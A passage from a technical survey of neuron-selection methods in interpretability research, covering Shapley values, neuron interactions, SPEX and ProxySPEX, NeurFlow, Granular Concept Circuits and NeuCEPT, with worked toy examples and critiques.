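- Two neurons that are interchangeable in every set get the same value.
- If the metric is a sum of two metrics, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Ghorbani and Zou illustrate the last property with hospitals that share a model but may not share patient data. Each hospital can compute the neurons' values on its own patients, and adding these up gives the values for the combined metric.

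In the four-neuron network y = min(1, a + b) + c × d, neuron a raises y by 1 if it returns before b and by 0 if it returns after. Each happens in half the orderings, so a and b each get 1/2. Neuron c raises y by 1 only if d is already there, which also happens half the time, so c and d each get 1/2. The values add up to 2, the full network's output, but all four are the same even though a and b are redundant and c and d work only together.

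Integrated gradients gave the same four scores, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose the output is p × q², where p and q are the activations of two neurons, both are 1, and the baseline is 0. Each neuron's Shapley value is 1/2, because the output is 0 unless both neurons are present. Integrated gradients, which moves both activations together in a straight line from 0 to 1, gives 1/3 to p and 2/3 to q. Shapley values depend only on the outputs when each neuron is either intact or ablated, not on the outputs in between.

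### Estimating the values

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters and therefore 2¹⁷²¹⁶ possible sets of filters, which is too many to evaluate. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate Shapley values by sampling, and focus on finding the k highest-valued neurons.

1. Put the neurons in a random order.
2. Ablate them one at a time in that order, and record how much the metric drops at each step.
3. When the metric falls below a threshold, stop and record a drop of 0 for all the remaining neurons.
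4. Update each neuron's average drop and the confidence interval around it.
5. Repeat with new orderings, but take new measurements only for neurons whose interval still contains the kth largest average. Finish when there are none left.

The last step comes from research on multi-armed bandits, where a gambler has to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. Once a neuron is clearly in or out of the top k, it needs no more measurements. On SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network with 2,976 filters, this approach needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary random sampling, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988. Early stopping gave roughly another tenfold reduction.

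On Inception-v3, with k = 100, the algorithm took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Conductance took 19 hours on the same cluster, and Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the two methods need about the same amount of computation. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. With the shorter formula from Shrikumar and colleagues, their 100 images with 50 points each would need only about 5,000 backward passes for all the filters together. Shapley values therefore take much more computation than gradient scores, and are worth using only if they lead to better selections.

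### What the top filters do

In Ghorbani and Zou's comparisons, removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

| Test | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to bring overall accuracy down to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
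| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after blocking an attack (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The search that found the carousel filters scored filters by their contribution to accuracy on one class and excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 class filters left the network barely able to recognize the class but didn't reduce its overall accuracy. Shapley values also identified class filters better than ablating filters one at a time, though Ghorbani and Zou show only four classes and tested each on 25 images. One of the top filters for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include them.

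The face experiment used SqueezeNet, trained to label faces as male or female, and measured its accuracy on photographs with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Removing the filters that hurt performance most, those with the most negative Shapley values, raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Choosing filters by conductance instead improved accuracy less and removed 105 filters, far more than the Shapley method.

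In the last test, an attacker changed images imperceptibly to make Inception-v3 give a chosen wrong label. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that this would not stop an attacker who knew which filters were removed and designed a new attack. The filters' Shapley values for the attack's success rate had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy, so a filter's importance depended heavily on the metric.

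These experiments remove the top filters together, so they are good evidence that those filters matter as a group, but they don't test their ranking within the group or show how they combine.

### Interactions between two neurons

The simplest way to measure how two neurons combine is to compare their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. The pairwise interaction of a and b is

I(a, b) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

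where v(ab) is the metric with only a and b intact, and v(∅) is the metric with everything ablated. In the four-neuron network, v(∅) is 0.

| Pair | v(both) | v(first alone) | v(second alone) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| c, d | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| a or b with c or d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A negative interaction means that two neurons overlap, and a positive one means that they depend on each other. The Shapley values don't show this difference because they split each interaction equally between the two neurons. Neuron a contributes 1 alone and gets half of its −1 interaction, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Neuron c contributes 0 alone and gets half of its +1 interaction, so its Shapley value is also 1/2.

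Interactions also distinguish this network from y = min(1/2, a) + min(1/2, b) + c²/2 + d²/2, although gradient scores could not. The second network's Shapley values are again 1/2 for every neuron, but all its pairwise interactions are 0.

Most experiments remove neurons from the intact network, which makes the signs easy to confuse. Neurons a and b overlap, so removing them together does more damage than the sum of their single ablation scores, while removing c and d together does less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found this extra damage from overlap in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered the logit difference by 0.28, close to the sum of their single effects, 0.30. Removing them together with their backups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the single effects, 0.67. Removing a random set of the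 same size had a roughly additive effect.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found interactions of both signs on the same task. One backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the main copying heads were ablated, as with a and b. Another head hurt performance in the intact model (−0.36) but helped after the same ablation (0.24). The heads that suppress the repeated name showed the opposite pattern with the earlier heads that supply information about its position. In all 36 pairs, removing either head reduced the other's effect, as with c and d.

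The word "redundancy" can refer to an interaction of either sign. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites a companion study of 20 pairs of learned features in a model of biological cells. Removing two related features together always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, with a median ratio of 0.74, which the paper calls redundancy. In the four-neuron network, c and d have a ratio of 1/2, while a and b do not have a ratio below 1. A low ratio would be expected from features on the same path, where removing either one already does much of the damage, so it does not show that one feature could replace the other.

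### Larger groups

The definition extends to a group R of any size by adding and subtracting the metric over all the subsets T of R:

I(R) = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) × v(T)

For three neurons this is

I(a, b, c) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅)

The interaction of three neurons measures what they do together beyond their single and pairwise effects. If I(R) is the interaction of a group R, the values of I(R) for all groups, including single neurons, add up to the total change in the metric. Ghorbani and Zou use this in their proof that the Shapley formula is unique. For a metric that equals 1 when all of R is present and 0 otherwise, the required properties force an equal split among the members of R. Any metric is a sum of such metrics weighted by I(R), so each neuron's Shapley value is the sum of I(R)/|R| over all the groups it belongs to.

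Scoring larger groups takes more computation because a group of k neurons has 2ᵏ subsets to test, and the number of such groups in a network of n neurons grows roughly as nᵏ. Inception-v3, for example, has about 148 million pairs of filters and 850 billion triples.

Interactions can also change with context, meaning which neurons outside R are left intact. The formula above ablates all of them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of scores that average over contexts. Shapley interactions weight the contexts by size, as Shapley values do, while Banzhaf interactions weight them all equally. In the four-neuron network, each pair's score is the same in every context because there are no interactions among three or four neurons.

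Stopping at pairs can be misleading when an effect depends on three or more inputs together. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) analyse an output that is 1 when an odd number of three on-off inputs are on. A missing input takes a random value, so knowing one or two inputs leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. One family of pair scores gives every pair 0 and misses the three-way effect. Another spreads that effect over the pairs and gives each +1/4 or −1/4, although no pair has an effect by itself. The first family would find the effect if it included triples, so I read this as a case against stopping at pairs rather than against interaction scores in general.

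Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each component three numbers instead of one. They measure the gain, meaning the reduction in prediction error, from adding the component to every possible set of the other components. The smallest gain is its unique part. Its redundant part is the gain from the component on its own minus the smallest gain, and its synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain from the component on its own. The same arithmetic works with y.

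| Neuron | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c or d | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any neuron in the network without interactions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The three numbers separate cases that the Shapley value does not distinguish, but finding the smallest and largest gains requires testing every subset of components. Aghilar and colleagues could test all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads in GPT-2, and the method separated redundant backup heads from pairs that work together. With 196 image patches, they had to sample subsets. A sample may miss the subset in which a component is least useful, which makes the component's unique part look too large.

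### Searching for the few interactions that matter

A search becomes feasible if most interactions are close to 0. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on this for the inputs of language models, such as words or sentences. They write the metric as a sum with one term for each group T:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of members of T that are in S)

For the four-neuron network, only 7 of the 16 coefficients F(T) are nonzero. The constant is 1, each single neuron has −1/4, the pair a, b has −1/4, and the pair c, d has +1/4. Helpful neurons get negative coefficients in this notation. Since the single-neuron coefficients are all equal, only the pair coefficients distinguish a and b from c and d.

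SPEX chooses which inputs to mask so that it can recover the large coefficients without listing every group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. It handled about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. It predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that give each input one score. In "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods treat "never" and "fails" as separate positive words, while SPEX finds the double negative.

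With 100 inputs, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using a second regularity. When a group had one of the strongest interactions, on average over 80% of its subgroups with one member fewer did too. Decision trees are good at learning this structure, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of them to predict the metric from which parts are present, then computes the interactions from the trees. Although the trees are a surrogate, the argument that a surrogate cannot rank neurons doesn't apply when the parts are the network's own components, because the training data then come from ablating those components.

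Butler and colleagues applied interaction scores to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, taking three layers (96 heads) at a time. They measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history for 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. They used the interactions to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, these heads gave higher accuracy than both heads chosen by their individual scores and the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in later layers. The test shows that the method can work on components, but it covers only one model and one school subject, so it doesn't show how widely the method works.

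ProxySPEX does less well when a large group interacts but its subgroups don't, as in the odd-number example. Its trees also introduce errors. Thies and colleagues developed ProxySHAP, which extracts interactions from trees faster and can correct the result using the difference between the trees' predictions and the real metric. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, none of which used neurons as players. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of model runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of up to k. For triples of filters in Inception-v3, the second condition would require far more than 296 million runs.

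Using larger components also reduces the computation needed. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats the layers of a language model as players, trains a small neural network to predict the performance of any set of layers, and estimates Shapley values from the predictions. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) keeps neurons as players and uses their values to decide which to retain when a network has limited capacity for learning new tasks. Interaction searches have so far covered around a hundred components or a few thousand inputs, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a large language model.

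### Averaging over broken networks

One objection to Shapley values is that they average over networks that never occur in use. The formula gives every set size equal weight, so a network with 90% of its neurons missing counts as much as one with 1% missing. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of the filters at random broke Inception-v3, so most of the average comes from networks that no longer work.

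Badly damaged networks contribute almost nothing to a filter's Shapley value, because removing another filter from them barely changes the accuracy, and early stopping sets these drops to 0. The ranking therefore depends on networks with most of their filters intact. Some filters still have to be removed, because removing one of two redundant filters has no effect until the other is gone.

This answers the worry about meaningless effects but exposes another weakness. Suppose a network works until 10% of its filters have been removed and then fails completely. A filter whose removal always hurts a working network gets credit only when it is among the first 10% removed, which happens a tenth of the time. One of two redundant filters gets credit only when both are among the first 10% and its partner is removed first, which happens 0.5% of the time. Its value is therefore a twentieth of the non-redundant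 filter's, compared with half in a network that never breaks. Real networks fail more gradually, but Shapley values may still reveal much less redundancy in a large, fragile network than in the four-neuron example.

### Fair shares and useful shortlists

A second objection is that a neuron's fair share of the credit doesn't show whether a researcher should examine it. If 20 neurons do the same job and any one of them is enough, each gets 1/20 of the credit. All 20 may then rank below a neuron that does a less important job alone. A researcher needs to examine one of the 20 to understand the network, but none of them may appear near the top of a ranking by Shapley value.

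Shapley values are also a poor guide to choosing which set of neurons to keep. In the four-neuron network, the values of any three neurons add up to 3/2, but keeping {a, c, d} gives y = 2 and keeping {a, b, c} gives y = 1. Choosing a set well requires the interactions between neurons as well as their individual values.

Sometimes the task is to divide responsibility among components, which is what Shapley values do. The face repair required finding the filters that lowered accuracy across many combinations, and Shapley values identified them. They also produced better shortlists than conductance in every comparison that Ghorbani and Zou report. The objection is strongest when the aim is to explain how a network works, because two neurons with equal shares may substitute for each other or work together, and a researcher would have to study these two cases differently.

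## Selecting neurons by their effect on other neurons

A neuron's effect on the output shows that it matters but not how it produces that effect, since many layers may lie between the neuron and the output. To find out, researchers can choose one neuron as a target and look for the neurons in the layer below that determine its response. They can then treat each neuron they find as a new target, extending the explanation one layer at a time.

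### Circuits read from the weights

Researchers first built such explanations by hand. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. The contributors aimed to work out what each neuron responds to and how it connects to the others.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, explain that once people know what the neurons in two neighbouring layers respond to, they can read the weights between them as an algorithm. For example, each neuron in one family responds to curved lines at a different orientation. These curve detectors have strong positive weights from earlier, simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The positive weights form the shape of a curve. In a later layer, a car neuron responds to windows at the top of its receptive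 field and wheels at the bottom.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their interpretation of the curve weights by building a new network and setting its weights by hand. Its curve neurons approximated those in the original network across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce neurons that behave the same way.

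The work was slow, however. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, although they understood the basics at first glance. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand to study a single neuron. Polysemantic neurons were the other obstacle. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the original project.

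### NeurFlow, step by step

Cao and colleagues automated the search with a method called NeurFlow. It takes images that the network assigns to one class, such as "bee", and cuts each into overlapping patches at full, half and quarter size, which gives about 2,500 patches in total. A neuron's concept is the set of 50 patches that activate it most strongly.

If removing some neurons from the layer below changes which patches are in the top 50, those neurons helped to define the concept. Let V(t) be the concept of a target neuron t, and let V(t | S) be its concept after someone removes the set of neurons S. The core concept neurons of t are

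the set S, with at most τ neurons, that makes |V(t) ∩ V(t | S)| as small as possible

where the vertical bars around the expression count the patches that the two concepts share. In most of the experiments τ is 16. An exact search is impossible even though it covers only one layer. A neuron in the last block of ResNet50, a common image classifier, takes input from 2,048 feature maps, and there are about 4 × 10³⁹ sets of 16 among them.

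NeurFlow therefore scores each neuron in the layer below separately, using integrated gradients from a baseline of zero with the target's activation as the metric. It adds up each neuron's scores over the 50 patches and the positions in the feature map. The τ neurons with the largest absolute scores become the core concept neurons. The full procedure for a class has five steps.

1. Take the output neuron for the class as the first target and find its core concept neurons in the layer below.
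2. Divide the target's 50 patches into semantic groups, so that a neuron that responds to both petals and leaves has a group for each. Two patches are similar if they produce similar average activations in the feature maps of the layer below. A clustering algorithm merges the most similar patches.
3. Recompute each core neuron's score on one semantic group at a time. Divide it by the sum of the absolute scores of all the target's core neurons on that group. The result is the weight of the connection between the core neuron and that semantic group.
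4. Make each core neuron a target in turn, and repeat the process layer by layer.
5. Cluster the semantic groups of the core neurons in the same way, and put two neurons together if each has a semantic group in the same cluster. The weight between two groups of neurons is the sum of the weights between their members.

Cao and colleagues deal with polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, by letting a neuron belong to several groups. This separates the meanings only partially, because there is a weight for each meaning of the target neuron but not for each meaning of the neuron that feeds it. If both neurons have five meanings, the pair gets five weights instead of 25. The clustering algorithm also always makes at least two groups, so it splits the patches of a neuron that has just one meaning.

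### Tests on two image classifiers

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, which has the same design as InceptionV1. They first checked whether the core concept neurons come close to the best possible set. For 50 target neurons and τ values of 10, 30 and 50, they compared the core neurons with 100 random sets of the same size. They removed each set and measured the loss as the share of the original 50 patches that stayed in the concept, so lower is better. The core neurons had a lower average loss in every layer tested. In the few cases where a random set did better, the difference was negligible.

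Beating random sets is weak evidence that the selected sets are close to the best. Most neurons in a layer have little effect on a given target, so a method that finds a few strong ones will beat almost any random set, even if its own set is not close to the best.

A comparison with weight-based selection is more informative. For 100 target neurons, Cao and colleagues also chose the 16 neurons with the largest weights into the target, as in the hand-built circuits. Removing NeurFlow's neurons instead lowered the loss by a further 0.082 in ResNet50, or about four of the 50 patches, and by a further 0.013 in GoogLeNet, or less than one patch. Gradients do have a practical advantage over weights, because they also work between layers that are not directly connected.

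Cao and colleagues also measured how well the scores predict the loss. They removed 500 random combinations of neurons and compared the loss with the sum of the neurons' absolute scores. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation fell as the combinations grew toward 50 neurons. Adding scores ignores interactions, so we would expect this decline if the removed neurons overlap or depend on each other, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Integrated gradients did better than most of the alternatives they tried, including relevance propagation and plain gradients, and about as well as a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values.

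The next test measured the network's accuracy on 50 classes, first with only the core neurons intact and then with only the core neurons ablated. The test covered single layers and all layers from the classifier down to a chosen depth. In both versions, the core neurons mattered far more than equal numbers of random neurons. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, ablating the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to 0, while ablating random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy less reliably with τ at 4 or 8 than at 16. With τ at 20 or 24, the loss of accuracy was negligible.

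Cao and colleagues then added 50% more neurons to each layer, chosen for their influence on the output, to see whether the core sets had left out anything important. The extra neurons made almost no difference in ResNet50 but improved performance by 25% in one layer of GoogLeNet. They describe this as a test of completeness, but it tests sufficiency, which is what the retained neurons can do alone.

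Selecting neurons by their effect on a target yields many of the same neurons as selecting them by their effect on the model's output. Cao and colleagues compared the core neurons from their method, NeurFlow, with equally large sets from NeuronMCT, which looks for neurons critical to the output. On average, the two methods shared 72% of their neurons in ResNet50 and 79% in GoogLeNet. The overlap with NeuCEPT, another output-based method, was only about half. A large overlap makes sense because NeurFlow's first target is the class output, so each later target already has some influence on it. NeurFlow mainly adds an account of how the selected neurons are connected and which image features they respond to.

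### The bees and the petals

That account is useful for debugging. Earlier researchers had concluded from image captions that ResNet50 associates flower petals with the class "bee". Captions can show only a correlation, so Cao and colleagues looked for neurons that might cause the error.

In the last block of ResNet50, the circuit for "bee" had three groups of neurons, whose patches showed pink petals, green backgrounds and bees respectively. The researchers measured how strongly each group responded to each image that the network had wrongly labelled as a bee. They divided each neuron's activation by its highest value in the data and took the geometric mean over the group, so a single inactive neuron brings the result close to 0. Most of the mislabelled images had high values for petals and green backgrounds. The captions had not revealed the bias toward green backgrounds.

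Ablating the neurons in these groups changed the predicted probabilities drastically, and the network no longer chose "bee", whereas ablating random neurons changed almost nothing. To check that the groups had the right names, Cao and colleagues looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most when they ablated each group. These images contained petals or green backgrounds, as the names predicted.

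This is good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to the mistake. It doesn't show that they are the only ones, since other neurons may carry the same information about petals. A repair would also need to preserve the network's accuracy on real photographs of bees, many of which contain flowers.

### Tracing forward from an image

NeurFlow works down from a class, so it finds only neurons that feed that class. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) instead starts with an image and works upward. It chooses as roots the neurons whose activation on that image ranks in the top 1% across the dataset, then applies two tests to every neuron in the next layer.

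- **Sensitivity.** They set the root to zero and measure how far the other neuron's activation falls, as a share of the total fall across the layer. If the activation rises, they count the change as 0.
- **Semantic flow.** They find the images that activate each neuron most strongly and compute the share of the root's top images that are also among the other neuron's top images.

A neuron that passes both tests joins the circuit and becomes the next starting point. The number of neurons kept isn't fixed. A statistical method for detecting extreme values sets the sensitivity threshold, and the semantic flow threshold is the layer's average. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones that Kwon and colleagues labelled sky, flags and a clock. Because the roots don't depend on a class, the method can also find features that several classes share, such as a wheel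 circuit for tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

To test the circuits, the researchers ablated all the neurons in them and recorded the average logit over 100 images. They compared this with the result of ablating the same number of neurons chosen from outside the circuits or at random.

| Network | Intact | Circuits ablated | Neurons outside ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
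| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter, but the experiment doesn't fully support Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the circuits are both faithful and complete. Ablating the circuits tests completeness in Arora and colleagues' sense, but the experiment doesn't test faithfulness, because it ablates only as many outside neurons as the circuits contain and leaves most of the network intact.

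Like any method that removes neurons one at a time, the sensitivity score can miss neurons that substitute for each other. In the four-neuron network, y = min(1, a + b) + c × d, with all four neurons at 1, the score would connect c and d to y but leave out a and b, because removing either a or b alone doesn't change y. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that testing all combinations would be more comprehensive but consider it infeasible.

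Counting rises as 0 removes inhibitory connections, which are essential to the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe. NeurFlow can keep these connections because it ranks neurons by absolute score. Gradients also did slightly better in a test by Kwon and colleagues, who removed connections in the last block of ResNet50 in order of importance. Performance fell slightly faster with a gradient-based method by Achyuta Rajaram and co-authors, which finds a single circuit for a set of images.

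### What the strongest responses leave out

Both methods describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the output comes from these inputs. They set each neuron in ResNet50 to zero in turn and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. They defined a neuron's total impact as the sum of the sizes of these changes.

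| Images that activate the neuron most | Average share of its impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images matters more than seven times as much as the average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. Weaker activations can also mean something different from strong ones. One neuron in the last stage of ResNet50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at its top images would miss the dogs.

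The measure may exaggerate the importance of weak activations because it adds up the sizes of the changes, whether they help or hurt, so thousands of tiny changes accumulate instead of cancelling out. But the evidence from the snow-and-dogs neuron does not depend on this measure, and it is enough to show that a neuron can have a second role that its top images don't show.

*Curve Detectors* had already considered the problem for one curve neuron, which is active in only 11% of cases and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues weighted each case by activation strength and found that clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They believe the true share is higher, because many of the remaining images contained subtle curves that the person sorting them had missed. The top images gave the right idea of this neuron, but confirming this took detailed study.

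The objection is less serious for NeurFlow than the table suggests. Its 50 patches are the top 2% of about 2,500, all from images of one class. If that class were a breed of dog, few patches would show snow, so the snow-and-dogs neuron's concept would probably consist of dogs. A neuron's concept therefore describes what the neuron does for that class, and may differ for another class. The objection is more serious for Granular Concept Circuits, which compares top images from the whole dataset. The snow-and-dogs neuron could fail the semantic-flow test with a dog neuron in the next layer even if the dog neuron depends on it.

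Cao and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that future methods cover a wider range of activations. When they varied the number of patches in a concept from 30 to 190, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average, which shows that the exact cutoff matters little. But even 190 patches are only the top 8%, so different neurons could still be responsible for a target's weaker responses.

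### How far this narrows the search

NeurFlow makes the selection problem smaller by considering one target and one layer at a time. Within that layer, it still ranks neurons individually, although the definition of core concept neurons concerns a whole set. The difference can matter. Suppose that y in the four-neuron network is the target, and that a fifth neuron e also feeds it:

y = min(1, a + b) + c × d + e/2

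There are 50 petal patches, on which a, b, c and d are 1 and e is 0, so y = 2. There are also 50 leaf patches, on which only e is 1, so y = 1/2. The target's concept is the 50 petal patches. For the leaf patches to replace them, y on the petal patches must fall below 1/2, which requires removing a, b and either c or d. With τ = 3, the sets that satisfy the definition are therefore {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}.

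If integrated gradients raises the whole layer from zero together, a, b, c and d each score 1/2 on every petal patch. The choice of three is then arbitrary, and two of the four possible choices leave the concept unchanged. If it raises each neuron alone, a and b score 0, and c and d score 1. The selection then always includes both c and d. Removing them with one of a and b leaves y at 1, so the concept doesn't change, although a different set of three would have replaced it completely.

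The scores can also miss neurons that keep other patches out of the concept. Suppose a neuron is active only on dog snouts and prevents the target from responding to them. Removing it could bring snouts into the top 50, so it belongs in the core set by definition. But NeurFlow computes scores only on the patches in the concept, where this neuron's activation is 0, so its score is 0. Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation could suppress a later curve detector in this way. A neuron that adds the same amount to the target on every patch gets a high score, even though removing it doesn't change which patches are in the top 50.

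Such mistakes also affect the layers below. NeurFlow looks for inputs only to neurons it has already selected, so if it misses a neuron, it may also miss the neurons that act through it. A larger τ makes this less likely but adds neurons to interpret. If τ is 16, the 16 neurons selected for the class output can lead to as many as 256 in the layer below, although many targets may share the same ones. Researchers also have to choose τ in advance, and a value that suits most targets may be too small for a neuron that combines many weak inputs. The automatic thresholds in Granular Concept Circuits let the number of selected neurons vary by target, but someone still has to decide how extreme a sensitivity score must be.

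Considering one layer at a time makes a better test possible. A target with 2,048 inputs has about 2.1 million pairs of inputs, and testing a pair requires recomputing only the part of the network between the two layers. For a few targets, researchers could test every pair to measure how often the two highest-scoring neurons are the best two to remove, which cannot be determined from the comparisons with random sets and large weights.

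## Selecting a set of neurons jointly

The best neurons to keep are not always the most damaging ones to remove, but a ranking puts the same neurons on top for either purpose. The four-neuron network y = min(1, a + b) + c × d, with all four neurons at 1, has four possible sets of three neurons.

| Set | y with only this set intact | y with this set ablated |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b, d} | 1 | 0 |
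| {a, c, d} | 2 | 1 |
| {b, c, d} | 2 | 1 |

The best sets of three neurons to keep are {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}, but the most damaging to remove are {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, so no single ranking can be right for both purposes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give every neuron 1/2, so they provide no basis for choosing among them. Ablation gives a, b, c and d scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it always selects c, d and one of a and b, which is one of the best sets to keep but not one of the most damaging to remove.

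To choose a set well, a method needs an objective that applies to the whole set. NeuCEPT uses a statistical objective, based on how much information a set of activations provides about the output. Mask learning uses a behavioural objective and trains a gate for every component to meet it.

### Neurons that screen off the rest

*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) looks for the smallest set of neurons in a layer such that, once their activations are known, the layer's other neurons add no information about the network's score for a class. Statisticians call such a set a Markov blanket.

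If the four neurons in the small network switch on and off independently, the blanket of y contains all four, because each changes y for some setting of the others. If c is instead on for every input, then y = min(1, a + b) + d, and c is no longer in the blanket because a constant carries no information. Ablating c would still lower y whenever d is on. NeuCEPT takes its inputs from one class at a time, so it can't detect a neuron that has the same activation on every image of that class, even if removing it would do a lot of damage.

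Ideally, Vu and colleagues would work backward through the network, as NeurFlow does. They would find the blanket of the class score in the last hidden layer, then the blanket of those neurons in the layer below, and so on. But this problem is NP-hard, and estimating the joint behaviour of so many neurons would take an impractical amount of data. They prove that, in every layer, the blanket of the class score lies inside the set that the backward search would find. They can therefore test each layer directly against the class score, although this may miss some neurons in the larger set.

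### Limiting false selections with knockoffs

Vu and colleagues estimate the blanket with Model-X knockoffs, a method that Emmanuel Candès and co-authors published in 2016. It gives every neuron an artificial copy as a control.

1. Record the layer's activations on many inputs from the class.
2. Generate a knockoff for each neuron. Swapping a neuron with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the neurons and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the output beyond what the real neurons carry.
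3. Measure how important each neuron and its knockoff are for predicting the output, and subtract the knockoff's importance from the neuron's. Call the difference W.
4. Select the neurons with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold for which

(1 + number of neurons with W ≤ −t) / (number of neurons with W ≥ t) ≤ q

A neuron outside the blanket is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative differences is an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. If 40 neurons have W ≥ t and 3 have W ≤ −t, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%.

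The method guarantees that the share of selected neurons outside the blanket is at most q on average over repetitions. Precision, the share of correct selections, therefore averages at least 1 − q. The guarantee doesn't limit how many neurons in the blanket the method misses, so an empty selection satisfies it. Because of the 1 in the estimate's numerator, any nonempty selection must contain at least 1/q neurons. In the four-neuron network, the estimate can't fall below 1/4, so the method selects nothing if the required precision is above 75%.

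Redundant neurons cause problems here too. If neurons a and b always have the same value, both {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} screen off the rest, so the unique blanket that the theory assumes does not exist. The knockoff test then selects neither a nor b, because a valid knockoff of a must have the same relation to b as a does. It must therefore equal b, and so also a, which makes W = 0. Neurons that are strongly correlated but not identical are also harder to detect. To deal with this, Candès and his co-authors grouped correlated variables and tested one representative of each group. Vu and colleagues did the same for the pixels of an image, but they grouped hidden neurons only after the selection, which cannot recover a neuron that the test has rejected.

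The guarantee also assumes that the joint distribution of the activations is known, but in practice Vu and colleagues have to estimate it from samples. They do not prove that the method tolerates errors in this estimate. They cite tests by Candès and colleagues in which rough estimates rarely pushed the share of false selections over the limit but made the method miss more of the relevant variables.

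### What NeuCEPT found

The true Markov blanket in a trained network is unknown, so Vu and colleagues tested their selections indirectly. They trained a small network to recognize the ten handwritten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as even or odd. The retrained network should still distinguish the five digits in each class, whereas a network trained only on even and odd has less need to. They used each method to select ten neurons in a layer, clustered the images by those neurons' activations, and checked how well the clusters matched the digits.

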